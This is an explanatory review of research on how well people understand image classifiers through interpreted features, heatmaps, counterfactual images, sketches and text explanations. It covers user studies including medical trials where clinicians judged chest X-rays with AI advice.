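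In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. This is a prediction test about one feature instead of the model's final answer. The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. They took the heatmap's value at the clicked point and found its percentile rank, *p*, among all the pixels. They also found the percentile rank of the heatmap's mean value, *p*<sub>μ</sub>, and gave a click at that level a score of 0.5. The score *s* is then:

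- if *p* is below *p*<sub>μ</sub>: *s* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*p*<sub>μ</sub> − *p*) / *p*<sub>μ</sub>
- otherwise: *s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*<sub>μ</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>μ</sub>)

Suppose a few bright pixels pull the mean activation up to percentile 0.70. A click at percentile 0.91 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.85. A click at percentile 0.35 scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25.

Random clicks average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, only when the mean sits at the middle percentile. In this example, 70 per cent of random clicks would land below the mean and average 0.25, and the other 30 per cent would average 0.75, for an overall average of 0.40. The scale therefore gives slightly lower scores to guesses about features that are active in only a small area.

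In the second task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers computed two scores from the descriptions:

- **Plausibility** is how well a description fits the photographs. CLIP, which can compare text with images, scored each description against small crops around the most active part of each of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19.
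- **Agreement** is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, according to a model that compares sentences.

### Which models people could read

The table gives the median scores, with the click score, which Colin and colleagues call localizability, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
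| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People's clicks still scored well above the 0.5 level for every model, so none was impossible to interpret. The small ViT-S scored within a point of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, so the divide between supervised and foundation models is less clear than the comparison with ViT-B suggests.

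Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though the model came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale across the models, so DINOv2 may not be especially misleading. But participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether more capable models were harder to interpret. They compared the scores with the models' performance at classifying images, labelling regions of a scene, and identifying which patches belonged to the same object. They found no significant correlations and concluded that the gap does not reflect a trade-off between interpretability and capability.

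Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. All six correlations with classification and scene labelling were negative, but they ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, so none was significant. These results are consistent with a moderate trade-off, but they might also be consistent with no relationship at all.

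### Small areas and broad categories

Readability did correlate strongly with how focal a feature was, meaning how far its activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this from heatmaps with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

*H* = (√*n* − *S*/*L*) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *S* is the sum of their values, and *L* is the square root of the sum of their squares. A heatmap of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0, 0 has an *H* of 1. *H* is 0 if all four pixels are equally bright, and about 0.59 if two are bright and two are dark.

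Across the six models, average *H* correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, because people can point at and name what a feature responds to when it is active only on a dog's ear, but when it is active over the dog, the grass and half the sky, they have to guess what those areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encouraged local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

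The formula ignores where the pixels are, so two bright pixels in opposite corners get the same score as two side by side. When Colin and colleagues used a rough measure of whether the active pixels were grouped together, only its correlation with agreement was significant. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a link between localised activity and readability but found no reliable one. They compared individual units, whereas the 2026 correlations compare whole-model averages, so both results could be right.

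Models that sorted the world into broad categories as people do also tended to have more readable features. For example, people would usually say that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. On one collection of such judgements, agreement with people correlated with readability at about 0.85 for all three measures. A second collection gave weaker correlations that weren't significant, and agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, showed no clear relationship with readability. Colin and colleagues calculated more than 30 correlations, so one or two could easily have reached significance by chance. The link between readability and focal features is less likely to be a fluke than the link with broad categories, since one of its correlations was significant at the 0.1 per cent level.

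### What the scores depend on

The click task scores participants against heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active. If a heatmap is inaccurate, a participant who understood the feature perfectly could still get a low score. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks using heatmaps made by a different method. Scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still ranked first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were now close behind, ahead of ViT-S (69.2). DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. The low scores of those two models seem reliable, but the claim that foundation models as a group are harder to interpret depends partly on the heatmap method.

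The original heatmaps were also used to measure how focal each feature was, so any errors in them could affect both that measure and the localizability score it was correlated with. The agreement score doesn't use the heatmaps directly, but participants saw heatmaps before writing their descriptions.

The researchers used CLIP to score the descriptions, but CLIP was also one of the models under test, so they tried six other scoring models. ViT-B always ranked above the four foundation models, with SigLIP last. CLIP's rank was less consistent, and with one scorer it fell below both DINO models. None of these scorers can check a description against the feature itself. Someone who writes "dog" for a feature that responds to fur will probably get a good score if most of the nine photographs show dogs. The researchers scored small crops partly to reward more specific answers.

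The autoencoders could also have influenced the results. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only 50 to 84 per cent of the original features had a close match in the new set. Leaving out the unmatched features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest.

Differences in how well the autoencoders captured each model's activity are harder to rule out as an explanation for the localizability scores. The autoencoders captured the least variation, 71 to 73 per cent, in ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP, the three models with the highest localizability scores. They may have picked up these models' simple features and missed the complicated ones. But Colin and colleagues point out that the autoencoders captured almost the same share of variation in ViT-S and ViT-B, whose localizability scores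 differed by nearly six points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The click task also needs a control like the one that exposed the weakness of the two-photograph task. The features had helped a model classify a photograph, so many were probably active on the photograph's main object. A participant who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object might do quite well, especially with models that had learnt from object labels. Colin and colleagues argue that people have to understand the feature because there is no wrong photograph to eliminate, but they don't report how well people click when the examples are uninformative.

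## Heatmaps and altered images that explain a classifier's decision

Someone who has to act on a classifier's decision, such as a gardener whose phone has labelled a leaf "diseased", cares more about why it gave that answer than about what the network's features respond to in general. Heatmaps are the most common pictures used to explain a single decision. Researchers have tested them on lay viewers dozens of times, and the results are poor enough that some have turned to altered photographs and sketches instead.

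### How a program makes a heatmap

Many of the user studies include a method called Grad-CAM. It works on a late layer of the network that still keeps track of position. The layer holds many small grids of numbers, one for each pattern it has learnt to detect, and each number records how strongly that pattern is present in one part of the photograph. The program calculates how much the score for the chosen label would rise if the numbers in a grid rose slightly, and averages the results to give that grid a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative total to zero:

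heatmap = max(0, *w*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here each *A* is a grid and each *w* is its weight. Suppose the duck classifier has a grid for rippling water, with a weight of 0.5 for the label "duck", and a grid for beaks, with a weight of −0.2. Over the pond, the water grid is 4 and the beak grid is 0, so the total is 2 and the program colours the area red. Over the bird's head, the water grid is 0 and the beak grid is 3, so the total is −0.6, which the program changes to 0. A viewer would conclude that the head made no difference, when it counted against "duck".

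Grad-CAM produces soft blobs rather than outlines because it stretches a coarse grid, often seven cells by seven, to cover the photograph.

Masking methods hide parts of the photograph and leave the network's internals alone. Extremal Perturbation (EP) searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest score for the label when the rest are obscured. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used sets covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the photograph and added them together, so the pixels in all four sets were the brightest. An EP heatmap marks pixels that would be enough for the label, while a Grad-CAM heatmap marks where the patterns that raise the label's score were active. Both look like a bright patch on a photograph, so a viewer who doesn't know which method was used can't tell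 what the patch means.

### One heatmap, three readings

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a heatmap for a photograph that a network correctly labelled "train". The red follows the lines underneath the train. They suggest that the network may have learnt to recognise trains by their rails, but the same red fits at least two other accounts. The three accounts lead to different predictions about new photographs:

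| What the network responds to | Empty railway track | Road with painted lines | Locomotive on a museum floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | "Train" | Not "train" | Not "train" |
| Any long lines near the bottom | "Train" | "Train" | Not "train" |
| The lower edge of the carriages | Not "train" | Not "train" | "Train" |

A viewer who knows exactly what red means and has a perfectly faithful heatmap could still not know which row is right. Alqaraawi and colleagues also show a photograph in which the network wrongly found a train, and the red lies along edges that merely look like rails. That favours the second row, but finding this out required another photograph and a mistake by the network.

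Some properties have no location for a heatmap to mark, such as the contrast or lighting of the whole image. And when the network fails to find a cat, its heatmap for "cat" is nearly empty, and the viewer can't tell what would have made the difference. Red over a cat's eyes also doesn't show whether wider pupils would raise the score for "cat" or lower it. (The method behind the train heatmap, layer-wise relevance propagation, does at least use blue for areas that counted against the label.)

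### The first user studies

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested how well 64 people with technical backgrounds could predict an image-classifying network's answers. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's answers, then predicted whether the network would find a cat in the new photograph or, in half the cases, a horse. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples. Those who saw heatmaps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant, and they were no more confident than the others.

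Even the better score is low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. (Participants didn't know this, and few people would expect a network to find a cat where there isn't one.)

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84 per cent of the heatmap group's answers were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs and ears, compared with 55 per cent in the group without heatmaps. That group mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps may draw attention away from important properties that have no specific location in the image.

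Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people can tell if a network's label is right, a task closer to everyday use. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score. Some groups also saw a heatmap, or the three most similar photographs with that label from the network's training images. One group's heatmaps came from a program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph without using the classifier. Some of the test photographs had tiny alterations designed to fool the network.

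| What participants saw | Correct on everyday categories | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and EP heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday categories, Grad-CAM added almost nothing, and a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier did about as well. On dog breeds, no picture raised the average. The drops with EP and with similar photographs were statistically significant, but the small drop with Grad-CAM was not. Heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog without picking out a distinguishing detail, and the similar photographs often showed a nearly identical breed.

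The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs in the researchers' collection, a far higher share than people would meet in ordinary use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the doctored photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, heatmaps appeared more helpful. On everyday categories, accuracy rose from 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.8 per cent with a heatmap. The heatmap of the most prominent object also helped, so some of the gain may have come from pointing people to the object rather than from explaining the decision.

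In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) hid the labels so that people had to judge by the explanation alone. They tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 950 people. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one explanation and decided whether the model's prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. With the other three kinds, they accepted 54 to 63 per cent of the incorrect ones.

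Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But they had no group without explanations, since people who saw neither labels nor explanations would have had no basis for their answers. The results therefore can't separate the pictures' effect on belief from a general tendency to say "yes".

Kim and colleagues' results for a network called BagNet are better evidence about how people read heatmaps. BagNet makes a heatmap for every possible label, adds up the values in each, and chooses the label with the highest total. The heatmaps therefore accurately show how BagNet decides, and its answer is the label with the reddest one. Given four heatmaps for a bird, people identified BagNet's answer 50.4 per cent of the time when it had classified the bird correctly and 30 per cent of the time when it hadn't, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers suspect that the heatmaps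 for the leading labels looked too similar.

People still valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 11 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### When knowing where is enough

Four years before the study that had people click on features, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave prediction tests to 723 people who passed their checks. Participants learnt about a network in three rounds. In each round they saw five images with the network's answers, most of them with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers measured a method's usefulness as

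usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

so a score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference.

The benefit depended on the task. One network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learnt to rely on the background. After the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 per cent of its answers, against 62.9 per cent for people who had seen no heatmaps, which gives a usefulness of 1.34. The second network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The best methods had an average usefulness of about 1.13 on this task. The third network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method significantly helped people predict its answers. The Grad-CAM group finished at 54.1 per cent and the group without heatmaps at 58.8 per cent.

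One group in each task saw heatmaps unrelated to the network. They did slightly worse on the dogs and the foxes than people who saw no heatmaps, and about the same on the leaves. The gains in the husky task therefore seem to have come from information about the network, not just from having something to look at.

When Colin and colleagues looked for the reason heatmaps failed on the foxes, the best match was how alike the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. Neither a standard measure of faithfulness nor the complexity of the heatmaps explained the failure. If the red covers snow in one photograph and grass in another, a viewer can easily guess what evidence the network used. But when it covers the ears of both animals, the viewer still has to work out whether the network responds to the ears' shape, their width at the base or something else.

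There were only three tasks, each with its own images, so many other differences between the tasks could have produced the same pattern. But the explanation also fits the train and the dog breeds, where people could describe the red area in several ways.

Later experiments had similar results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Some found benefits, but more found no effect, and harm was not uncommon. Heatmaps also led people to assume that the AI was right when it was wrong or uncertain.

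### Scores on paper and choices on screen

User studies are slow, so developers often rate heatmaps with automated metrics. One metric, Deletion, measures how quickly the network's confidence falls as pixels are blacked out, starting with those marked most important in the heatmap. A fast fall suggests that the heatmap highlighted the pixels that influenced the network's decision.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heatmaps that score highest on the formulas are also the ones people use best. They compared Grad-CAM with two other methods. LIME hides sections of the image and records the effect, while Guided Backpropagation traces positive contributions back to individual pixels and mostly marks edges. They analysed responses from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 categories, participants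 looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified that category correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven formulas. It scored 0.07 on Deletion, where lower is better, while the other two methods scored 0.13. But people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They were off by 18.1 points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Grad-CAM users were also wrong about individual photographs least often, 37 per cent of the time, though only the difference from LIME was statistically significant. Participants trusted the three kinds of heatmap about equally and were equally satisfied with them.

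The differences are small, and no group worked without heatmaps, so the study ranks the methods but doesn't show that any of them helped. Its results are still a good reason not to choose a heatmap for people by formula alone. Some formulas even favored heatmaps that were less useful to people. Among the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps, for example, those that scored better on one measure of faithfulness led to worse estimates.

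The developer must also decide how to draw the numbers. Suppose the calculated importance is 0.9 on a dog's head, 0.5 on its body and 0.2 on the lawn. An overlay that shows everything above 0.6 marks only the head. With a cut-off of 0.4 it marks the whole dog, and with 0.1 it marks the lawn as well. A viewer who sees only one of these pictures could easily assume that the marked area depends only on the network, when it also depends on the developer's cut-off.

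Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether the area marked by an overlay matched an object in a photograph. They varied the range of importance values shown and compared on/off masks, contour lines and smooth heatmaps. The kind of overlay affected the answers. People accepted areas that extended beyond the object more readily than areas that covered too little of it, and they were more likely to see a match when the importance values were nearly all very high or very low. The task does not test whether a heatmap is faithful. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a model may answer "grass" while its heatmap closely matches a beagle, which would lead a viewer to expect the answer "beagle".

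People can mistake an overlay's colours for those of the photograph. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures of skin lesions with a grey mask over the less important areas. One participant said the uneven grey looked like uneven colour in the lesion, which is a warning sign of melanoma.

### Changing the photograph

A counterfactual image can show which property affected a classifier's decision by altering that property. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a system that alters one property at a time. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a generator turns the numbers back into a photograph. Training penalises both if the rebuilt photograph looks different from the original or gets a different score from the classifier. The score penalty matters most when the classifier relies on fine detail. When the researchers trained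 the generator on eye scans without any input from the classifier, it produced only scans that the classifier labelled healthy.

StylEx then searches for the numbers in the generator that affect the classifier's decision. It raises or lowers one number at a time, makes new versions of many photographs, and records the average change in the classifier's score. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the photographs whose scores changed enough, and repeats the search with the rest. For a classifier that judges how old a face looks, the number with the largest effect controls glasses. The viewer sees a face with and without glasses, along with the classifier's score for each version.

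In a user study, participants watched two short animations of one property changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same property. They were right 93 per cent of the time for a cat-and-dog classifier and 98 per cent for the age classifier. For properties found by an earlier method, the figures were 65 and 85 per cent. Other participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used "glasses" for the top property of the age classifier.

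People could see what was changing in the pictures and mostly agreed on what to call it. But they didn't have to predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph, so the study didn't show whether the pictures helped them understand the classifier.

Earlier systems changed every relevant property at once, which makes the result much harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a cat. A system widens the pupils, lowers the ears and opens the mouth, and the score falls to 30 per cent. A viewer cannot tell whether the ears caused the whole drop, or whether the mouth mattered at all. Separate pictures might show that the pupils alone lower the score to 80 per cent, the ears alone to 75 and the mouth alone to 88. The viewer would then know that all three matter, but these drops add up to only 27 of the 60 points. The other 33 depend on the combination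 of changes, which pictures of single changes cannot show.

StylEx can also search for combinations of changes. In one example with a diseased leaf, three changes had small effects separately but together switched the classifier's answer to "healthy". Ten or fewer changes switched the cat and dog classifier's answer for only 25 per cent of photographs. Reaching 94 per cent took 40 changes, and few viewers would study 40 pairs of pictures to understand one decision.

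### A test with invented animals

To test whether counterfactual images help people understand a classifier, an experimenter needs to know which features the classifier uses. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals made of blocks for this purpose. A Peeky has one pair of legs tucked inwards, while a Stretchy has that pair extended outwards. When the legs were hard to judge, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, which encouraged the network to use colour as well. The researchers changed one property at a time and confirmed that the network relied mainly on the legs, less on colour and a little on the shape of the blocks. Changes to the background or the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

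They used a network that can run backwards. It turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), and calculates its score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. To make a counterfactual image, the program moves the list in the direction of the weights, *w*, and converts it back into an image:

new image = φ<sup>−1</sup>(φ(*x*) + α*w*)

The step size α controls how much the score changes. The same network classifies and generates the images, so no separate generator can add details of its own.

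Participants marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the network. One group saw rows of counterfactual images that changed gradually from one animal to the other. Another saw a much simpler display of 50 ordinary images in five columns. The columns ranged from images the network was very certain were Peekies to images it was very certain were Stretchies.

| Property | Did the network rely on it? | Correct with counterfactual images | Correct with the simple grid |
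|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. The counterfactual images helped people notice the legs and the colour. People who saw the grid often dismissed colour because they could see both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, and assumed that a relevant property would have no exceptions.

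The result for the background was poor because its colour drifted very slightly along each row of counterfactual images, by 0.045, compared with 0.66 for the legs on the same scale. Twenty-one people mentioned the drift, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered. Another 29 did not see the drift and so correctly called the background irrelevant.

A third group saw images with highlighted regions meant to represent concepts the network had learnt. This group scored 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One participant, looking at rows in which the whole animal was highlighted, wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, and Sixt and colleagues had designed the animals with this problem in mind.

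### Sketching the reasons

SketchXplain, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, draws the evidence as a line sketch. For a photograph of a face, one network predicts the expression by way of a set of facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw. Grad-CAM estimates where each movement appears. Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the program fades the lines in areas that mattered less. It uses what remains to place 24 curved strokes, then adjusts them about 1,000 times to minimise

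−cos(*s*, *p*) − 0.1 cos(*s*, *t*) + 0.01κ

CLIP, a model that compares images with text, converts the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label into lists of numbers, *s*, *p* and *t*. The cosine, cos, is higher when two lists are more alike, and κ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The program therefore favours smooth sketches that resemble both the photograph and the label.

The label term can make a sketch less faithful. If the network mistakes a grimace for a smile, this term pushes the sketch towards a smile. It has a small weight, and the program drops it for the last 30 per cent of the adjustments, but the finished sketch may still match the label better than the face did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sketches are plausible accounts of a decision and don't trace the network's internal workings.

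Their largest user study had 176 participants. Each saw pictures of 72 faces for 33 to 167 milliseconds, then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. At the shortest exposure, people matched the AI's label more often with the sketches or simple outlines than with the original photographs. With more time, they matched it most often with the photographs. At every exposure except the shortest, the sketches conveyed the facial movements better than any other type of picture apart from the photographs.

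Plain heatmaps came last, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers showed them without the photograph of the face, to avoid giving away information from it. Viewers saw only coloured blobs. Heatmaps that left the important parts of the photograph visible did better.

The study measured how quickly people could read the AI's label from a picture. An emoji of a smiling face would probably also do well on this test, though it contains no information about why the network answered "happy". Participants didn't predict the network's answers for new faces. They also didn't try to spot its mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

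They also asked 19 people to think aloud while looking at faces, and 10 people without clinical training to do the same with skin lesions. Several liked the sketches, and one noticed wrinkles they had missed in the photograph. For the lesions, the researchers laid the sketches over the photographs because few lay people could recognise a lesion from its lines. One participant used the strokes near the edge to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical, but another said the lines took time to understand. These sessions didn't measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the sketches improved anyone's diagnosis.

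A sketch also shows all of its evidence at once, such as lowered eyebrows, a wrinkled nose and a tight mouth, with darker strokes for the more important lines. Viewers have to learn what the shading means, and some found the fainter strokes distracting. Even those who understand it can't tell whether the eyebrows would have been enough without the mouth. To find out, they would need a second picture of the same face with the mouth relaxed, and the network's classification of it.

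## Doctors shown heatmaps, text or both

Many of the problems with heatmaps seem solvable by adding a sentence of text. A doctor looking at a red patch on a chest X-ray can't tell whether the program responded to a cloudy area of lung or to the rib in front of it, and a few words could clarify this. But the text may also be wrong, and the doctor may believe it. Medicine is a good field for comparing the risks of unclear heatmaps and wrong text, because researchers can check a doctor's answer against the judgement of specialists.

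### How radiologists explain an X-ray

Doctors already explain pictures to each other in words. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, observed 13 radiology practitioners, seven fully qualified and six in training, explaining chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. They spoke as if a qualified radiologist, a trainee or a medical student had asked for a second opinion.

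The explanations tended to follow the same steps. In a simplified example, the speaker points out a place ("this blob"), says it might be a ground-glass opacity because of its hazy shape, infers an infection such as COVID-19, and suggests a follow-up scan. The technical name helps because radiologists know which conditions cause a ground-glass opacity. Speakers can also express doubt at any step, so the listener learns whether the speaker is unsure that the blob is real or unsure what it means.

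They also adapted to the listener. Explanations for students averaged 280 words, compared with 110 for qualified radiologists, and contained about eight times as many remarks on how to recognise a finding.

A heatmap does only the first of these steps. It marks all the places at once, in no order, and doesn't name what is there or connect one place with another. Uncertainty, if shown, is usually a single number for the whole diagnosis, and students and specialists see the same picture. Kaufman and Kirsh conclude that these limits are why heatmaps fail many users. But they studied only the speakers, so they can't show that listeners understood the explanations or reached better diagnoses.

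### Eighty X-rays and four kinds of help

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with text. Their 85 participants, mostly from the UK and Romania, were medical students and doctors who had learnt to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They knew enough to disagree with an AI system but still needed to consider its output.

Each participant read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. For each X-ray, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. One block showed the suggestion alone, one added a Grad-CAM heatmap, one added a written explanation and one added both. The researchers presented the blocks as four different AI models, but the same classifier made every suggestion. They chose the X-rays so that it was right 70 per cent of the time.

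The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, which link a finding to evidence such as the location and size of a shadow. The model's input included the classifier's answer, so a wrong suggestion of pneumonia could come with a sentence in a radiologist's style giving evidence for pneumonia.

Three expert radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. They also rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, since an explanation can describe the lungs accurately without reflecting what the classifier relied on. They also don't always match whether the suggestion was right. The AI might rightly suggest pneumonia while the text puts it in the wrong lung, or wrongly suggest pneumonia while the heatmap marks a real shadow that has some other cause.

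Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the suggestion was right and whether the explanation's rating was in the upper or lower half:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heatmap | −6.2 points |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against both together | −7.3 points |
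| Wrong suggestion, higher-rated explanation | Text against no explanation | −10.1 points |
| Right suggestion, lower-rated explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 points |
| Right suggestion, lower-rated explanation | Text against both together | +5.7 points |
| Explanation and suggestion both good or both poor | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 points |
| Explanation and suggestion both good or both poor | Both together against heatmap | +4.5 points |
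| Explanation and suggestion both good or both poor | Both together against text | +7.1 points |

Some of these differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the combination still gave a significant improvement when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion.

Kayser and colleagues therefore call the combination the most useful type of explanation. That is a little strong, because a hospital can't show only explanations whose quality matches that of the advice without first knowing which advice is right. When explanation and advice didn't match in quality, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 with the combination, though the second drop narrowly missed significance. The radiologists who set the standard also agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.45 to 0.50, so some of the "wrong"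 suggestions may be debatable.

### Understood better, or just believed?

Participants accepted 67.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. They agreed more often but did not become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as they should have if they had got more out of the text than out of the heatmaps. Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

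People who become more willing to agree with an AI can appear more skilled. Suppose text explanations made people accept both correct and incorrect suggestions 5 percentage points more often. If the AI were right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, though they would be no better at spotting errors. If a study reported only overall accuracy, text would appear to have improved their judgement.

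Accuracy also depended more strongly on whether the radiologists had rated the explanation as correct when it was a heatmap than when it was text. With heatmaps but not text, participants who rightly rejected a suggestion found the explanation more useful the less correct it was, presumably because a red patch in an irrelevant place revealed the error.

Participants liked the text anyway. On average, they ranked the model with text first and the model with heatmaps last, behind the one that gave no explanation. They also estimated that the heatmap model was 17 per cent less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate.

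These results suggest that people believed the text more without getting more from it. However, the study did not test what participants thought an explanation meant, and they may have understood the sentences perfectly. For example, a participant could understand the false statement "There is a shadow at the base of the left lung" and still make the mistake of accepting it without finding the shadow on the X-ray.

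In the doctoral thesis *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, Kayser (2025) writes that over-reliance on text led to more diagnostic errors in the study. That is true of the cases in which the AI was wrong, but not of the study as a whole.

### A heatmap over the wrong part of the body

A larger trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, found that doctors mostly didn't benefit from heatmaps, even deliberately absurd ones. The earlier result therefore doesn't establish that doctors notice when a heatmap is absurd.

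The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged the first two cases without AI. In the next six, they also saw an AI model's estimates, and about half of the participants saw heatmaps too. Three of these six cases used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

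Researchers trained one biased model to predict age, which affects bone density, and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of the model's heatmaps, with colour over bones outside the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent. The table shows how far it moved from there.

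| AI model | Estimates only | Estimates and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 points of the lost accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that the team had thought the heatmaps' faults were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

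The heatmap over the bones seems to have been faithful, since a model that predicts age could well use bone density. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice where the colour was, realise that bones reveal age, and conclude that the estimate was weak evidence about pneumonia. The accuracy figures don't show which step failed. The participants were also answering a web survey. Most of their work is treating patients, so radiologists might have done better.

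A colleague could have supplied the missing steps by saying, "This score is high because the bones look old." The trial had no group that saw text, so it can't show whether a written explanation like this would have worked. A program that wrote its text from the diagnosis already chosen, as Kayser's did, might well have described signs of pneumonia instead.

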